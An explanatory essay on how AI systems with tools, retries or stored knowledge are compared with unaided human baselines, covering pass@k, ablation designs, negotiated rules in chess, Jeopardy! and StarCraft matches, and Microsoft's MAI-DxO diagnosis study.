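# Comparing tool-assisted AI systems against unaided human baselines

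## What a human baseline is and which conditions it fixes

A human baseline is the score that a specified group of people achieved on a test under specified conditions, which researchers compare with an AI system's score. Reports that a system has reached or passed "human level" in chess, diagnosis, mathematics or programming rely on such baselines. In many of these comparisons, the AI system could run code, look things up, try many times or compute for days, while the people could do little or none of that. A gap in scores can then come from a difference in skill, in conditions, or in both, and readers cannot tell which from the scores alone.

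A human baseline depends on who takes the test, so the same test can have more than one fair figure for human performance. On the ImageNet test, which uses a large collection of pictures sorted into categories, the test-taker names up to five categories for a picture and gets the point if one of them is right. For a beginner's score, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used five people, all members of the group or their friends, who took the test with no time limit. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. For a trained score, it used the better of two annotators who had studied the categories and practised on a few hundred images. That annotator got about 95% right.

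Researchers disagree about who should make up a human baseline. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that AI studies tend to test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers. They try to estimate how the world's population would do on each question. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) prefer a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system could easily beat the median of either group and still do worse than every specialist in the field.

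A crossing is the first time an AI system's score on a test passes a stated human baseline. Freedom to Tinker (2018), a blog, describes the usual picture, in which the human error rate is a flat line and the AI error rate falls exponentially until it meets that line. The height of the flat line, and so the date of the crossing, depends on which people are tested and under what conditions. The winner of the 2010 ImageNet contest had an error rate of 28.2%, worse than the weakest of AI Impacts' five testers. AlexNet, the 2012 winner, had an error rate of 15.3%, which beat the median tester but not the best. In 2015, a system with a 4.5% error rate passed the trained annotator.

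People use such dates to judge how fast AI moves through the human range of skill, and therefore how long the world might have between a system that performs like an amateur and one that outperforms experts. On the ImageNet figures, that interval was three years. AI Impacts (2020) put it at about twenty years for the video game StarCraft and more than thirty for draughts, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) also gives more than thirty for Go. If the AI side acquires a new tool between the two dates, the interval looks shorter than growth in skill alone would have made it. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* was meant to time these intervals but became mostly an analysis of the advantages and disadvantages that programs have against people in each task.

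### Affordances

An affordance is anything outside a test-taker's own skill that the test conditions let it use. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) applies the term to AI systems and distinguishes affordances from capabilities. A system's affordances determine which of its capabilities it has the opportunity to express. The same is true of people. A physician with a textbook, for example, has an affordance that a physician without one lacks. A person who works without references, calculators, code execution, helpers or AI is unaided, and a test-taker with the tools named in the comparison is tool-equipped.

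Seven affordances commonly differ between the two sides:

- Calculation and code: a model writes a short program to check a million cases, and the person has a pencil.
- Retrieval: a model looks up the statute that the person has to remember.
- Elapsed time: a system computes for three days on problems that people get for an afternoon.
- Number of attempts: a program submits fifty answers and keeps the best result, while the person hands in one.
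- Parallel copies: a hundred copies of a model work side by side for an hour.
- Helpers: a second model checks the first one's drafts, and the person works alone.
- Interface: a game program receives the position of every piece as data, where a player has to find it on a screen.

A time budget, meaning how long a test-taker may work, should specify whether it counts clock time or labour time, because a hundred copies working for an hour use one hour on the clock and a hundred hours of labour. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), in its advice on comparing AI agents with human-led workflows, warns that equal clock time does not make resources equal, and recommends also counting workers, processor time, the text a model processes and human attention. Interfaces can be impossible to equalise. Burnell and colleagues note that language models take in text directly, without needing to see or hear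 it, which people cannot do. "Matched conditions" therefore means a design in which people and AI have the same tools, time, attempts and information as far as possible.

Whether an affordance is a flaw in a test depends on what the test is for. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events. If the system has a search engine, the score measures its skill at searching instead of its memory. They also find it odd to credit a model with what the software around it adds, which they compare to concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Even so, they favour testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use and outsiders often cannot separate the parts. Their condition is that the people in the baseline get the same tools.

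### One attempt or many

Three similar terms describe how attempts are counted, and the scores they refer to can differ enormously. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves when it gives one answer to each. Under pass@k, a problem counts as solved if any one of k answers is correct. In best-of-n, the model produces n answers, some rule picks one, and the grader marks only that one.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the standard way to calculate pass@k. Drawing exactly k answers and checking them gives a noisy figure. So they generate a larger number, n, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that a random draw of k would include at least one correct answer:

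pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all problems,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance of drawing nothing but failures. Suppose a model produces ten answers to a problem and one is right. Its pass@1 on that problem is 10%. There are 252 ways to draw five answers from the ten, and 126 of them miss the correct one, so its pass@5 is 50%.

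The same paper shows how much the measures can differ on a real test. OpenAI's Codex-S, an early model for writing code, faced 164 short programming problems, each with automatic tests to check the answer. It solved 37.7% with one attempt per problem and 77.5% when any of 100 attempts could count. When the researchers generated 100 attempts but submitted only the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. Generating 100 attempts therefore raised the score by about 40 points with a perfect judge to choose among them, but by only about 7 points when the choice relied on the model's own probabilities. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k is equivalent to picking the best of k attempts with an oracle that already knows which ones pass the tests.

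*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) later found the same bottleneck. In its experiments, at least one sample was correct for nearly every problem, but majority voting and scoring by a separate model both stopped improving before 100 samples. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes more generally that additional samples raise the final score only if they are varied enough and the method for choosing among them is reliable.

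A pass@100 score counts a problem as solved if any of 100 answers is correct, so comparing it with the scores of people who gave one answer each favors the AI system. Pass@100 can still be a reasonable measure of usefulness, because a programmer with a thorough set of tests can keep trying until something passes. Chen and colleagues defend repeated sampling partly on that ground. But a human programmer could also run the tests and try again, so a fair comparison has to state both sides' attempt budgets, meaning how many answers each side may generate or submit before one is scored. The ImageNet comparison is fair in this respect because people and programs both have five guesses.

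### The four cells

Take one affordance, say a code interpreter, and test both sides with it and without it. That gives four scores:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | A0 | A1 |
| People | H0 | H1 |

Many headlines report A1 − H0. This comparison runs diagonally across the table, changing the test-taker and the conditions at once. It splits in two ways. Adding and subtracting A0 gives

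A1 − H0 = (A1 − A0) + (A0 − H0),

which is what the tool adds to the AI's score, plus the gap when both sides are unaided. Adding and subtracting H1 gives

A1 − H0 = (A1 − H1) + (H1 − H0),

which is the gap when both sides have the tool, plus what the tool would have added to the people's score. A1 − A0 is the result of an ablation, which means running the same test again with one affordance removed to see how much of the score it supplied.

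Here are three invented tests, with scores in per cent, in which the AI has the same 25-point lead on the diagonal:

| Test and tool | A0 | A1 | H0 | H1 | A1 − H0 | A0 − H0 | A1 − H1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long calculations, code interpreter | 50 | 80 | 55 | 82 | 25 | −5 | −2 |
| Reading X-rays, reference atlas | 75 | 80 | 55 | 62 | 25 | 20 | 18 |
| Data analysis, programming software | 50 | 80 | 55 | 57 | 25 | −5 | 23 |

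On the calculations, the AI's 25-point lead over unaided people comes from the interpreter. Without the interpreter, the AI scores 5 points below people, and the tool adds 30 points to its score (−5 + 30 = 25). When both have the interpreter, the AI scores 2 points below people, and taking the tool away from people lowers their score by 27 (−2 + 27 = 25).

The AI still leads on X-rays when both it and the people have the atlas. Without the atlas, the AI was 20 points ahead. The atlas adds only 5 points to the AI's score and 7 to the people's, which leaves the AI 18 points ahead.

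Data analysis is more awkward, because there the two matched comparisons disagree. Suppose the people in the sample cannot program. The software adds 30 points to the AI's score and only 2 to theirs, so the AI loses by 5 when nobody has the software and wins by 23 when everybody does. In general

(A1 − H1) − (A0 − H0) = (A1 − A0) − (H1 − H0),

so the two matched gaps are equal only when the tool is worth as many points to people as to the AI. Neither gap is the "real" one. Handing people a tool also isn't the same as giving them the skill to use it, and with a sample of programmers H1 would probably be much higher.

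Real tool effects can be as large as the invented ones. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese financial certification exams, tested every model both without tools and with a terminal and web access. All scored higher with tools, and one gained 29.9 points. The gap between the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) and the best proprietary model shrank from 12.4 points to 4.4. Some of that shrinkage may be a ceiling effect, since the leader reached 97.3 and had little room left to gain.

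### Why two cells usually stay empty

Most published comparisons fill only two of the four cells. The most obvious reason is money, since running a model again without its tools takes some computing, whereas filling H1 means recruiting people, paying them and giving them hours to work. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems build AI agents, notes that non-AI baselines of any kind are rare in tests of agents. Its own baseline used two people per task, each with a soft limit of four hours. With samples that small, one unusually poor performance can change the baseline a lot.

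Timing makes the problem worse because a team typically measures people once, when it creates the test, and later reports reuse the result. Meanwhile, the AI systems gain code execution, web search and scaffolds (software that prompts a model repeatedly, gives it tools or combines several of its answers). A comparison that began as A0 against H0 can therefore become A1 against H0 without anyone deciding to change it. Poor documentation makes the change hard to spot. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines and judged the usual methods neither rigorous nor well documented enough.

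H1 is also hard to define. People with web access may find the test's published answers, and a search engine may now show them an AI-written summary. AppSci-Bench let participants use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. This brought their conditions closer to the agent's and to ordinary work, but it also means that their scores measure people and AI together.

On the AI side, A0 can also be missing. A developer that wants to show what its product can do has little reason to publish the score without tools, and if the tools are built in and the inner workings are secret, nobody outside the company may be able to measure it. Some studies fill more cells. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) filled three by testing a model with and without a scaffold alongside physicians who had no references.

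## Chess, Jeopardy! and StarCraft: matches with negotiated conditions

Researchers who compare a model with people usually set the conditions for both sides. But in public matches between machines and famous players, the players had reputations and prize money at stake, so they argued about the conditions, and organisers wrote some of the resulting terms into the rules. Those rules show what strong players found unfair about facing a computer, and the games give some idea of how much the rules helped.

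### Opening books and endgame tablebases

Chess programs of the 1990s and 2000s relied on stored material as well as calculation. An opening book is a database of moves for the first part of the game, drawn largely from grandmaster play. Each move often has a weight that determines how likely the program is to choose it. While the position is in the book, the program looks up its reply instead of calculating one. In 1977, 14 of the 16 programs at the world computer championship already had an opening book.

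An endgame tablebase labels every position with a given handful of pieces as a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play. Programmers build it by starting from every possible checkmate with those pieces and working backwards, move by move. A program can also use the table long before the game reaches one of these positions. If a line of play it is examining leads to one, the program can replace its own estimate with the exact result.

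Grandmasters also study openings and endings and remember many of them, but a player who consulted a reference book during a tournament game would be cheating. A chess program routinely looks up stored openings and endings during play. Its human opponent cannot do this, whether the stored knowledge counts as a tool or as part of the player.

### Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1997

In May 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a six-game match by 3.5–2.5 to Deep Blue, an IBM machine that examined about 200 million positions a second. In the second game, which Deep Blue won, it played its first nine moves from its opening book and the next eight automatically from an "extended book", a statistical summary of some 700,000 grandmaster games. It made 17 of its 45 moves before it needed to search. In a game the year before, a configuration error left Deep Blue without its ordinary opening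 book, but the extended book still reproduced known theory up to move 13. Kasparov won that game, though one game can't show how much the missing book mattered.

Kasparov complained mostly about a lack of information. Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* recounts that IBM had prepared in secret and that Kasparov said it would not give him printouts of the machine's calculations. For a rematch, he demanded the logs of ten Deep Blue games in advance. A grandmaster preparing for a human opponent would have had years of published games to study.

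Kasparov also objected that the machine could change during the match. *Man vs Machine*, a page on his website, describes programmers and chess experts altering Deep Blue between games. He is a party to the dispute, but IBM's condensed *Rules* for the 1996 match, which Kasparov won, had gone further, allowing IBM to replace any of the hardware or software even during a game.

The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat had some sympathy with Kasparov, since IBM was both his opponent and the sponsor, but they noted that this had not bothered him in 1996. They also declined to conclude that Deep Blue was now the better player, because they thought Kasparov had played better chess but failed to convert his chances.

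### Kramnik against Deep Fritz, 2006

Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, got far better terms when he played Deep Fritz in Bonn in November and December 2006. Deep Fritz, a version of a commercial program, ran on a machine that examined about eight million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. In *Kramnik-Deep Fritz starts today*, Doggers wrote that the match's "odd rules" were an answer to the common complaint that an opening book and tablebases give the computer a definite advantage.

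ChessPro's *Kramnik* gives the rules in full. While Deep Fritz was playing from its book, a screen showed Kramnik the book's entry for the position on the board. It listed every stored move, how many grandmaster games had included it, how those games had turned out, and the weight the program gave it. Once the program began to calculate, the operator told the arbiter, who turned the screen off. Frederic Friedel (2022), writing for Fritz's publisher in *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*, adds that the screen could come back on, and that it did so in the first game, which left the book after Kramnik's seventh move and rejoined it a few moves later.

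During the match, the Fritz team could change its opening book only between games and only in two ways. It could change the weights of moves already in the book, and it could add up to ten half-moves (five by each side) to the opening line of the most recent game. The arbiter entered the changes himself. After each game he tried to reproduce the opening on a separate copy of the program, and Deep Fritz could lose the game if a discrepancy went unexplained.

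The tablebases were limited to positions with at most five pieces, including kings. This was a modest restriction, since six-piece tables already existed. If the game reached a position in the tables, the arbiter stopped the clocks and the operator told Kramnik the result the tables gave. If that result was a draw, it counted as a draw offer. The rules also explicitly allowed the program to consult the tables during its calculations, and Kramnik was not told about those lookups.

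Kramnik could also practise against the program. The rules required the Fritz team to give him the final match version by 1 October, eight weeks before the first game. After that, the team could only fix bugs and had to report each fix to him. The organisers promised to try to find him a training machine similar to the one he would face. Friedel writes that Kramnik had received the latest version "many months earlier", which fits the rules only if he started with a version that was not yet final. Either way, he could play as many training games as he liked against his actual opponent, which no challenger for a human title can do. After each match game, his team received a printout of the program's evaluations, search depth and thinking time, which was close to what Kasparov had asked IBM for.

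Kramnik alone could also adjourn a game to another day after six hours or 56 moves, and the rules did not forbid him from analysing the position overnight with helpers or his own computer. This made little difference, because at least four of the six games were over by move 47.

World chess champion Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz, drawing four games and winning none (FIDE, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, 2006). Müller, in *Historical riddle* (2020), calls it the last big match between man and machine and says it is still unclear whether Kramnik could have won his favourable endgame in game one.

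Neither defeat obviously came from the stored material. In game two, Kramnik had at least an equal position when he moved his queen and overlooked that Deep Fritz could checkmate him on the next move. Deep Fritz had been displaying a forced draw. Friedel quotes a Russian trainer who thought the mating pattern was too rare for grandmasters to recognise by habit, and a grandmaster commentating in Bonn also missed it. A player can find a mate in one without a tablebase or a search of eight million positions a second, but never missing one requires attention that never lapses, which no rule could give Kramnik. If he had drawn that game, he would still have lost the match 3.5–2.5.

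In game six, Deep Fritz left known theory at move 10 with a rook manoeuvre that, according to ChessBase, nobody had played before. Kramnik later allowed a decisive pawn advance at move 25, which he saw immediately after making his own move. By then the program had been playing without its opening book for some time, so calculation explains Kramnik's loss better than lookup does.

The display gave Kramnik nearly equal access in the opening, but it showed only the entry for the current position, so he could not page ahead to see where a line would lead. The tablebase rule did less to equalise access, because he learned a position's correct result only after reaching it, while the program could use such results to decide which positions to aim for. Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion, thought the compromise was wrong in principle. Doggers quotes him as saying that the computer should have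 had neither its opening book nor its endgame tables. Removing them would have been an ablation, whereas the organisers mostly tried to give the human player some of what the program had.

### Chess networks without search

Since 2006, chess programs have become so much stronger than people that matches on equal terms are no longer interesting. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites Elo ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, two of the strongest engines, as of April 2026. Kramnik's rating was around 2800 in 2006. Elo ratings measure strength relative to other rated players, and the engines' ratings come from games among computers, so they do not convert exactly into human ratings.

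Nobody in Bonn proposed taking away the program's search, meaning its examination of possible continuations move by move, because little would have remained of Deep Fritz. Neural networks made that ablation possible. AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, and Leela, an open-source program built on the same method, use a network to judge positions and a search to look ahead. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, entered both in a tournament with and without the search:

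| Program | Network picks a move directly | Network judges the position after each legal move | Network with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The figures are Elo ratings within that tournament. Under the usual formula, a player rated D points above an opponent can expect a score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Search added 440 rating points to the better of Leela's two searchless versions, so the full program should score about 93% against that version. AlphaZero's search added 478 points. The middle column still involves a little calculation, because the program has to look one move ahead to judge the resulting positions.

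The same paper describes a new network that DeepMind built to play without search, rated 2299 in the tournament. On the website Lichess it reached 2895 against people in blitz, a form of chess in which each player has only a few minutes. Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level, but limit the claim to human opponents. Against other programs on Lichess, the network was rated 2299. It also had a little help from Stockfish, because it tended to switch between winning plans without finishing the game. When the network rated all five of its best moves as more than 99% certain to win, the researchers checked this with Stockfish and, if its evaluation matched, played Stockfish's choice among them.

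The system's training data still came from search. Stockfish had produced it by evaluating about 15 billion moves, which would have taken a single copy 8,864 days. The network learned to approximate Stockfish's evaluations and then played without repeating the calculation. Almost every new game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data, so the network could not have relied on memorised positions alone.

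Better designs have reduced the computing needed during play. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports a network that picks its move after evaluating the position once and is slightly stronger than DeepMind's, with a thirtieth of the computation. In one endgame, it correctly rated a position as a probable draw, while Stockfish, after examining 11 billion positions, rated it as overwhelmingly won for one side.

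Networks without search can also make human mistakes. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position in which Leela's network could give checkmate in one move, which even the shallowest search would have found. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and preferred another, at 35.8%. The mate was a queen move to h7, the same move that Kramnik had overlooked in Bonn.

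These results make it hard to attribute the strength of today's chess programs to speed alone, because much of that strength remains when search is removed. They provide little evidence about Deep Fritz, which evaluated positions far more crudely. The comparison also has a mismatch that favors the humans, since the people who lost to DeepMind's network on Lichess could think several moves ahead, while the network played without search.

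### Watson and the buzzer, 2011

*Jeopardy!* is an American television quiz in which the host reads a clue and the first contestant to buzz in gets to answer. IBM built Watson, a question-answering system, to play it. In a two-game match broadcast in February 2011, Watson finished with $77,147, compared with $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, two of the show's greatest champions.

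Watson had no internet connection during its Jeopardy! games, but it could search about 200 million pages that IBM had loaded onto its disks, including the full text of Wikipedia. It ran these searches on 90 servers, while Jennings and Rutter had to rely on memory. The internet ban kept out live information and outside help but left Watson's ability to look things up almost intact.

The two sides also negotiated over the clues. IBM worried that the show's writers might compose clues to trip up a machine, so the match used clues they had written for ordinary, unaired episodes. The organisers left out clues that depended on sound or pictures. Watson received each clue as electronic text when it appeared to the other players, so it did not have to hear the host or read the board. Because Watson could not hear its opponents, at least once it repeated a wrong answer that Jennings had just given.

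The buzzer caused the longest argument. Contestants may not buzz until the host has finished reading the clue and a staff member has switched the buzzers on, and anyone who presses early is locked out for a fraction of a second. Human contestants watch for a light that shows the buzzers are on. Watson received an electronic signal instead and could respond in about eight milliseconds, far faster than a person can react. At the show's request, IBM fitted a mechanical finger so that Watson had to press a physical button, but it was still faster. IBM argued that good players listen to the host's rhythm and time their press to coincide with the light, which Watson did not try to do. Jennings replied that a person can manage this only some of the time, whereas Watson could press at the right moment on every clue.

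I think most readers will agree that Jennings had the stronger argument, at least for clues that all three contestants could answer. On those clues, whoever buzzed first got the money. The final totals therefore combine knowledge and reaction time, and we can't separate the two from the totals alone. A written round in which all three contestants answered every clue would have separated them.

In 2020, nine years after Watson's Jeopardy! match, OpenAI reported a result that partly shows how well a program can answer trivia without a stored library. After seeing 64 sample questions, its language model GPT-3 correctly answered 71.2% of the questions in a test called TriviaQA, with no text to search. A specially trained system that did search Wikipedia had scored 68.0%. As in chess, the network itself now supplied what earlier programs had found by searching during play.

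### AlphaStar and the camera, 2019

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build and command armies in real time on a map much larger than the screen. A human player sees one part of the map at a time and has to keep moving the view, called the camera. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. Areas its own units could not see stayed hidden, as they do for people, but AlphaStar saw the rest of the map all at once and never had to choose where to look.

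DeepMind published the results in January 2019 and noted that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than its opponents. Players objected that the average hid how fast the program acted at important moments. In battles it could briefly act faster than any person could, with perfectly accurate clicks, while many of a professional's clicks are redundant.

On the day of the announcement, Komincz played a live game against a new version that had to move a camera, and he won. The camera may have contributed, but we can't tell how much from one game with so many changes. The new version had trained for only about a week, though DeepMind's internal tests rated it nearly as strong as the earlier one. Komincz had also played AlphaStar five times by then, and he found that he could make it march its army back and forth by repeatedly threatening its base with a small force.

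DeepMind's next test was much better designed. The version of AlphaStar it described in *Nature* in October 2019 was restricted to a camera view of the game and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute, which also limited short bursts of actions. Wünsch approved the limits. AlphaStar then played under anonymous accounts on the game's public European server, against players who had agreed they might face it. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each of the game's three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players. The best professionals were in the remaining 0.2%, so it passed a very high human baseline, but not the highest. DeepMind's later StarCraft research, including *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), focused on learning from recorded games rather than new matches against champions.

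This version still received the positions and properties of units as data. Each agent in the first matches had also trained on the equivalent of up to 200 years of play.

### What the rules could not equalise

Over these matches, organisers became fairly good at equalising access and interface. They could show a player the program's opening book, give a machine a mechanical finger to press the buzzer, or narrow its view of a map. They had no way to equalise memory or speed of calculation. Kramnik could see the opening book on a screen, but he could not remember it as the program did, and no adjournment would have let him check eight million positions a second. AlphaStar's action limit restricted how often it could act but did not limit the computation behind each action.

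Before the Bonn match, Levon Aronian, another leading grandmaster, suggested that a person had a chance against a computer only by using one too. That would have made the two sides more equal in calculation, but it would also have turned the contest into one between two machines, with a grandmaster helping one of them.

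## Microsoft's diagnosis system against physicians with and without references

Nobody replayed the Bonn match under different rules, so we can only guess how the rules affected the score. A medical study comes closer to measuring this kind of effect. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that an AI system had correctly diagnosed about four times as many difficult cases as practising physicians, whom they had not allowed to look anything up. In October 2026, the company published a new version of the study in *Science* in which some physicians could use textbooks and the internet. Those physicians got 36% of the cases right, compared with about 22% for physicians without references and 83% for the AI system.

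### How SDBench runs a case

The cases come from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which doctors work through a real patient's illness and reveal the diagnosis at the end. The journal chooses them because they are difficult and instructive. Nori and colleagues built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) by turning each of 304 consecutive cases, published between 2017 and 2025, into a dialogue.

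Most earlier tests gave the test-taker the whole write-up at once, with the useful findings already picked out. In SDBench, the physician or program starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case begins with a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina who has a fever and failing lungs, and gives one blood value and a line about his chest images. The test-taker can then ask about the patient's history or examination, order a test, or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

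A language model called the gatekeeper, OpenAI's o4-mini, answers the questions. It has the full case file, including the diagnosis, but physicians wrote rules that limit its answers to what a clinician could learn from each request. It reports a scan's result only if someone orders that scan, and it does not interpret results or respond to vague requests. For example, a test-taker must order a complete blood count specifically, because "blood work" is too broad.

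The published cases don't include every test that someone might reasonably order. At first the gatekeeper replied that such results were unavailable, but this hinted that the test-taker was on the wrong track. The researchers therefore had it generate a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case, without revealing that the result was made up. A panel of physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possibly problematic, and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

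A second model, the judge, marks the final answer against the published diagnosis on a five-point scale. Scores of four and five count as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. The judge is OpenAI's o3, which also produced the best AI diagnoses in the 2025 study, so it was marking its own answers. To check for bias, Microsoft's in-house physicians re-marked 56 AI diagnoses and 56 human ones. They disagreed with the judge on only five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict. Bias that small could not produce a gap of 60 points.

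SDBench also estimates what each diagnosis would cost. Consecutive questions count as one $300 physician visit until the test-taker orders a test. Test prices come from a large American health system's 2023 list. Without the cost estimate, a program could score well by ordering every available scan and biopsy. The prices are only a rough proxy for the other reasons to limit testing, such as pain, risk and delay.

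### One model in five roles

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, is a scaffold that can run on top of almost any language model. It makes a single model play five doctors who discuss the case:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate the leading candidates.
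- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and suggests tests that could rule it out.
- Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to reveal much.
- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After the discussion, the panel makes one of the three moves that SDBench allows. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, spent $3,431 and reached the wrong diagnosis. In MAI-DxO's run, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a poison inside the hospital in the first round. The panel asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a targeted blood test confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

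Microsoft also tested several variants. In the budgeted version, the panel sees the estimated price of its tests before ordering and can cancel them. In the ensemble version, several panels work through the same case independently and a further panel chooses the final diagnosis. This resembles best-of-n with a model as the selector, except that each panel can also collect different evidence. Microsoft adds up the cost of all the tests the panels order, counting duplicates once. The ensemble works through the case several times before submitting one diagnosis, whereas a physician works through it once.

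### The 2025 result

For the human baseline, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They questioned the same gatekeeper the programs used, through a chat window. They made 764 diagnoses on the 56 newest cases, which the researchers had withheld from the team developing MAI-DxO.

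| Test-taker | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, unaided | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, budgeted | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The best physician got 41% right, less than GPT-4o, which was already an old model by then.

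The AI scores cover all 304 cases and the physicians' score covers only 56, but this difference doesn't favor the AI, because the programs tended to do slightly better on those 56 newer cases. MAI-DxO without a budget scored 83.9% on them, two percentage points more than on the full set.

Most of the lead came from the underlying model. The ensemble beat the physicians by 65.6 points, and o3 alone, with a short prompt and no panel, beat them by 58.7. The scaffold added the other 6.9 points, about a tenth of the gap. Without the ensemble, the scaffold added 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant. It helped weaker models much more, and the average gain across all the models Microsoft tested was 11 points. With o3, the scaffold mainly saved money. o3 alone spent heavily on tests, while the panel with a budget was about as accurate for less than a third of the cost.

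A model might also have seen the published cases in training, even though the journal keeps them behind a paywall. But most of the 56 newest cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and the programs did about as well on them as on the older ones, so memorized answers can't explain much of the 2025 lead.

### Why the physicians could not look anything up

Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. One reason they gave was that the journal's cases are online, so a physician might find the answer by searching. The other was that they wanted to measure the physicians' "intrinsic diagnostic capabilities", and search engines now show AI-written summaries that could supply a diagnosis.

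Readers soon objected that physicians routinely look things up, especially in cases as strange as these. On this view, the study took away a normal part of the job and then measured how badly physicians did without it. The paper concedes much of this in its limitations, noting that physicians in practice are free to consult textbooks, colleagues, search engines, the guidelines in electronic records and even language models.

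Physicians might find the published case online, which is a good reason to block the journal's website. It is a weaker reason to withhold an ordinary medical textbook, which would not contain the write-up of this patient. Measuring intrinsic ability justifies a complete ban, provided the conclusion is about what physicians can work out from memory. But a claim that the system is four times as accurate as physicians sounds like a claim about medical practice, and the 20% baseline is too low to support that.

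Neither the AI system nor the physicians had references to consult in 2025, though the objection can give the impression that the AI system did. The instructions to the models working alone let them ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis, and MAI-DxO could do the same three things. Neither the models nor MAI-DxO had a search engine, a medical database or a code interpreter.

A language model learns from far more medical text than anyone could read, and it retains much of it. Physicians can't do this, which is partly why they use reference books. The model's knowledge is inside the model itself, unlike Deep Fritz's opening book, so no ablation can remove it.

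### The 2026 version, with references

The *Science* study used the same 304 cases and also tested physicians with references, which the earlier study had not done. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources. MAI-DxO, now running on OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 83%.

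The original gap was 83 − 22 = 61 points. References raised the physicians' score by 36 − 22 = 14 points, closing 14/61, or about 23%, of the gap. Because the published percentages are rounded, the share could be anywhere from about 21% to 24% on that account alone.

This calculation treats the two groups of physicians as equivalent. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese column on the study, refers to the physicians with references as a separate group, which suggests that different people worked under the two conditions. If one group was more skilled or made more effort, that difference explains part of the 14 points. However, both groups were generalists working alone on the journal's cases, and the unaided score is close to the previous year's 19.9%. The choice of cases probably matters little too. If the physicians again saw only the newest cases, the 2025 results suggest an effect of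 perhaps two points on the AI's score.

Internet access also brought back the problem that had led to the ban. Some physicians may have found a published case or read an AI-written summary above their search results. Either would have helped raise their score to 36%, so ordinary medical references may have added less than 14 points. But if many physicians had found the published answers, they should have scored far higher than 36%.

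The system was 3.8 times as accurate as unaided physicians and 2.3 times as accurate as physicians with references. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported the second comparison as "more than twice". The 2.3 figure is the better one for a claim about generalists at work.

It also reverses the usual imbalance, because the physicians had a library and the internet, while MAI-DxO could choose among questions, tests and a diagnosis but had no search tool. The physicians were still 47 points behind. The comparison doesn't include an AI system with a search engine. Such a system would probably do at least as well as one without, so adding it would be more likely to widen the gap than to narrow it.

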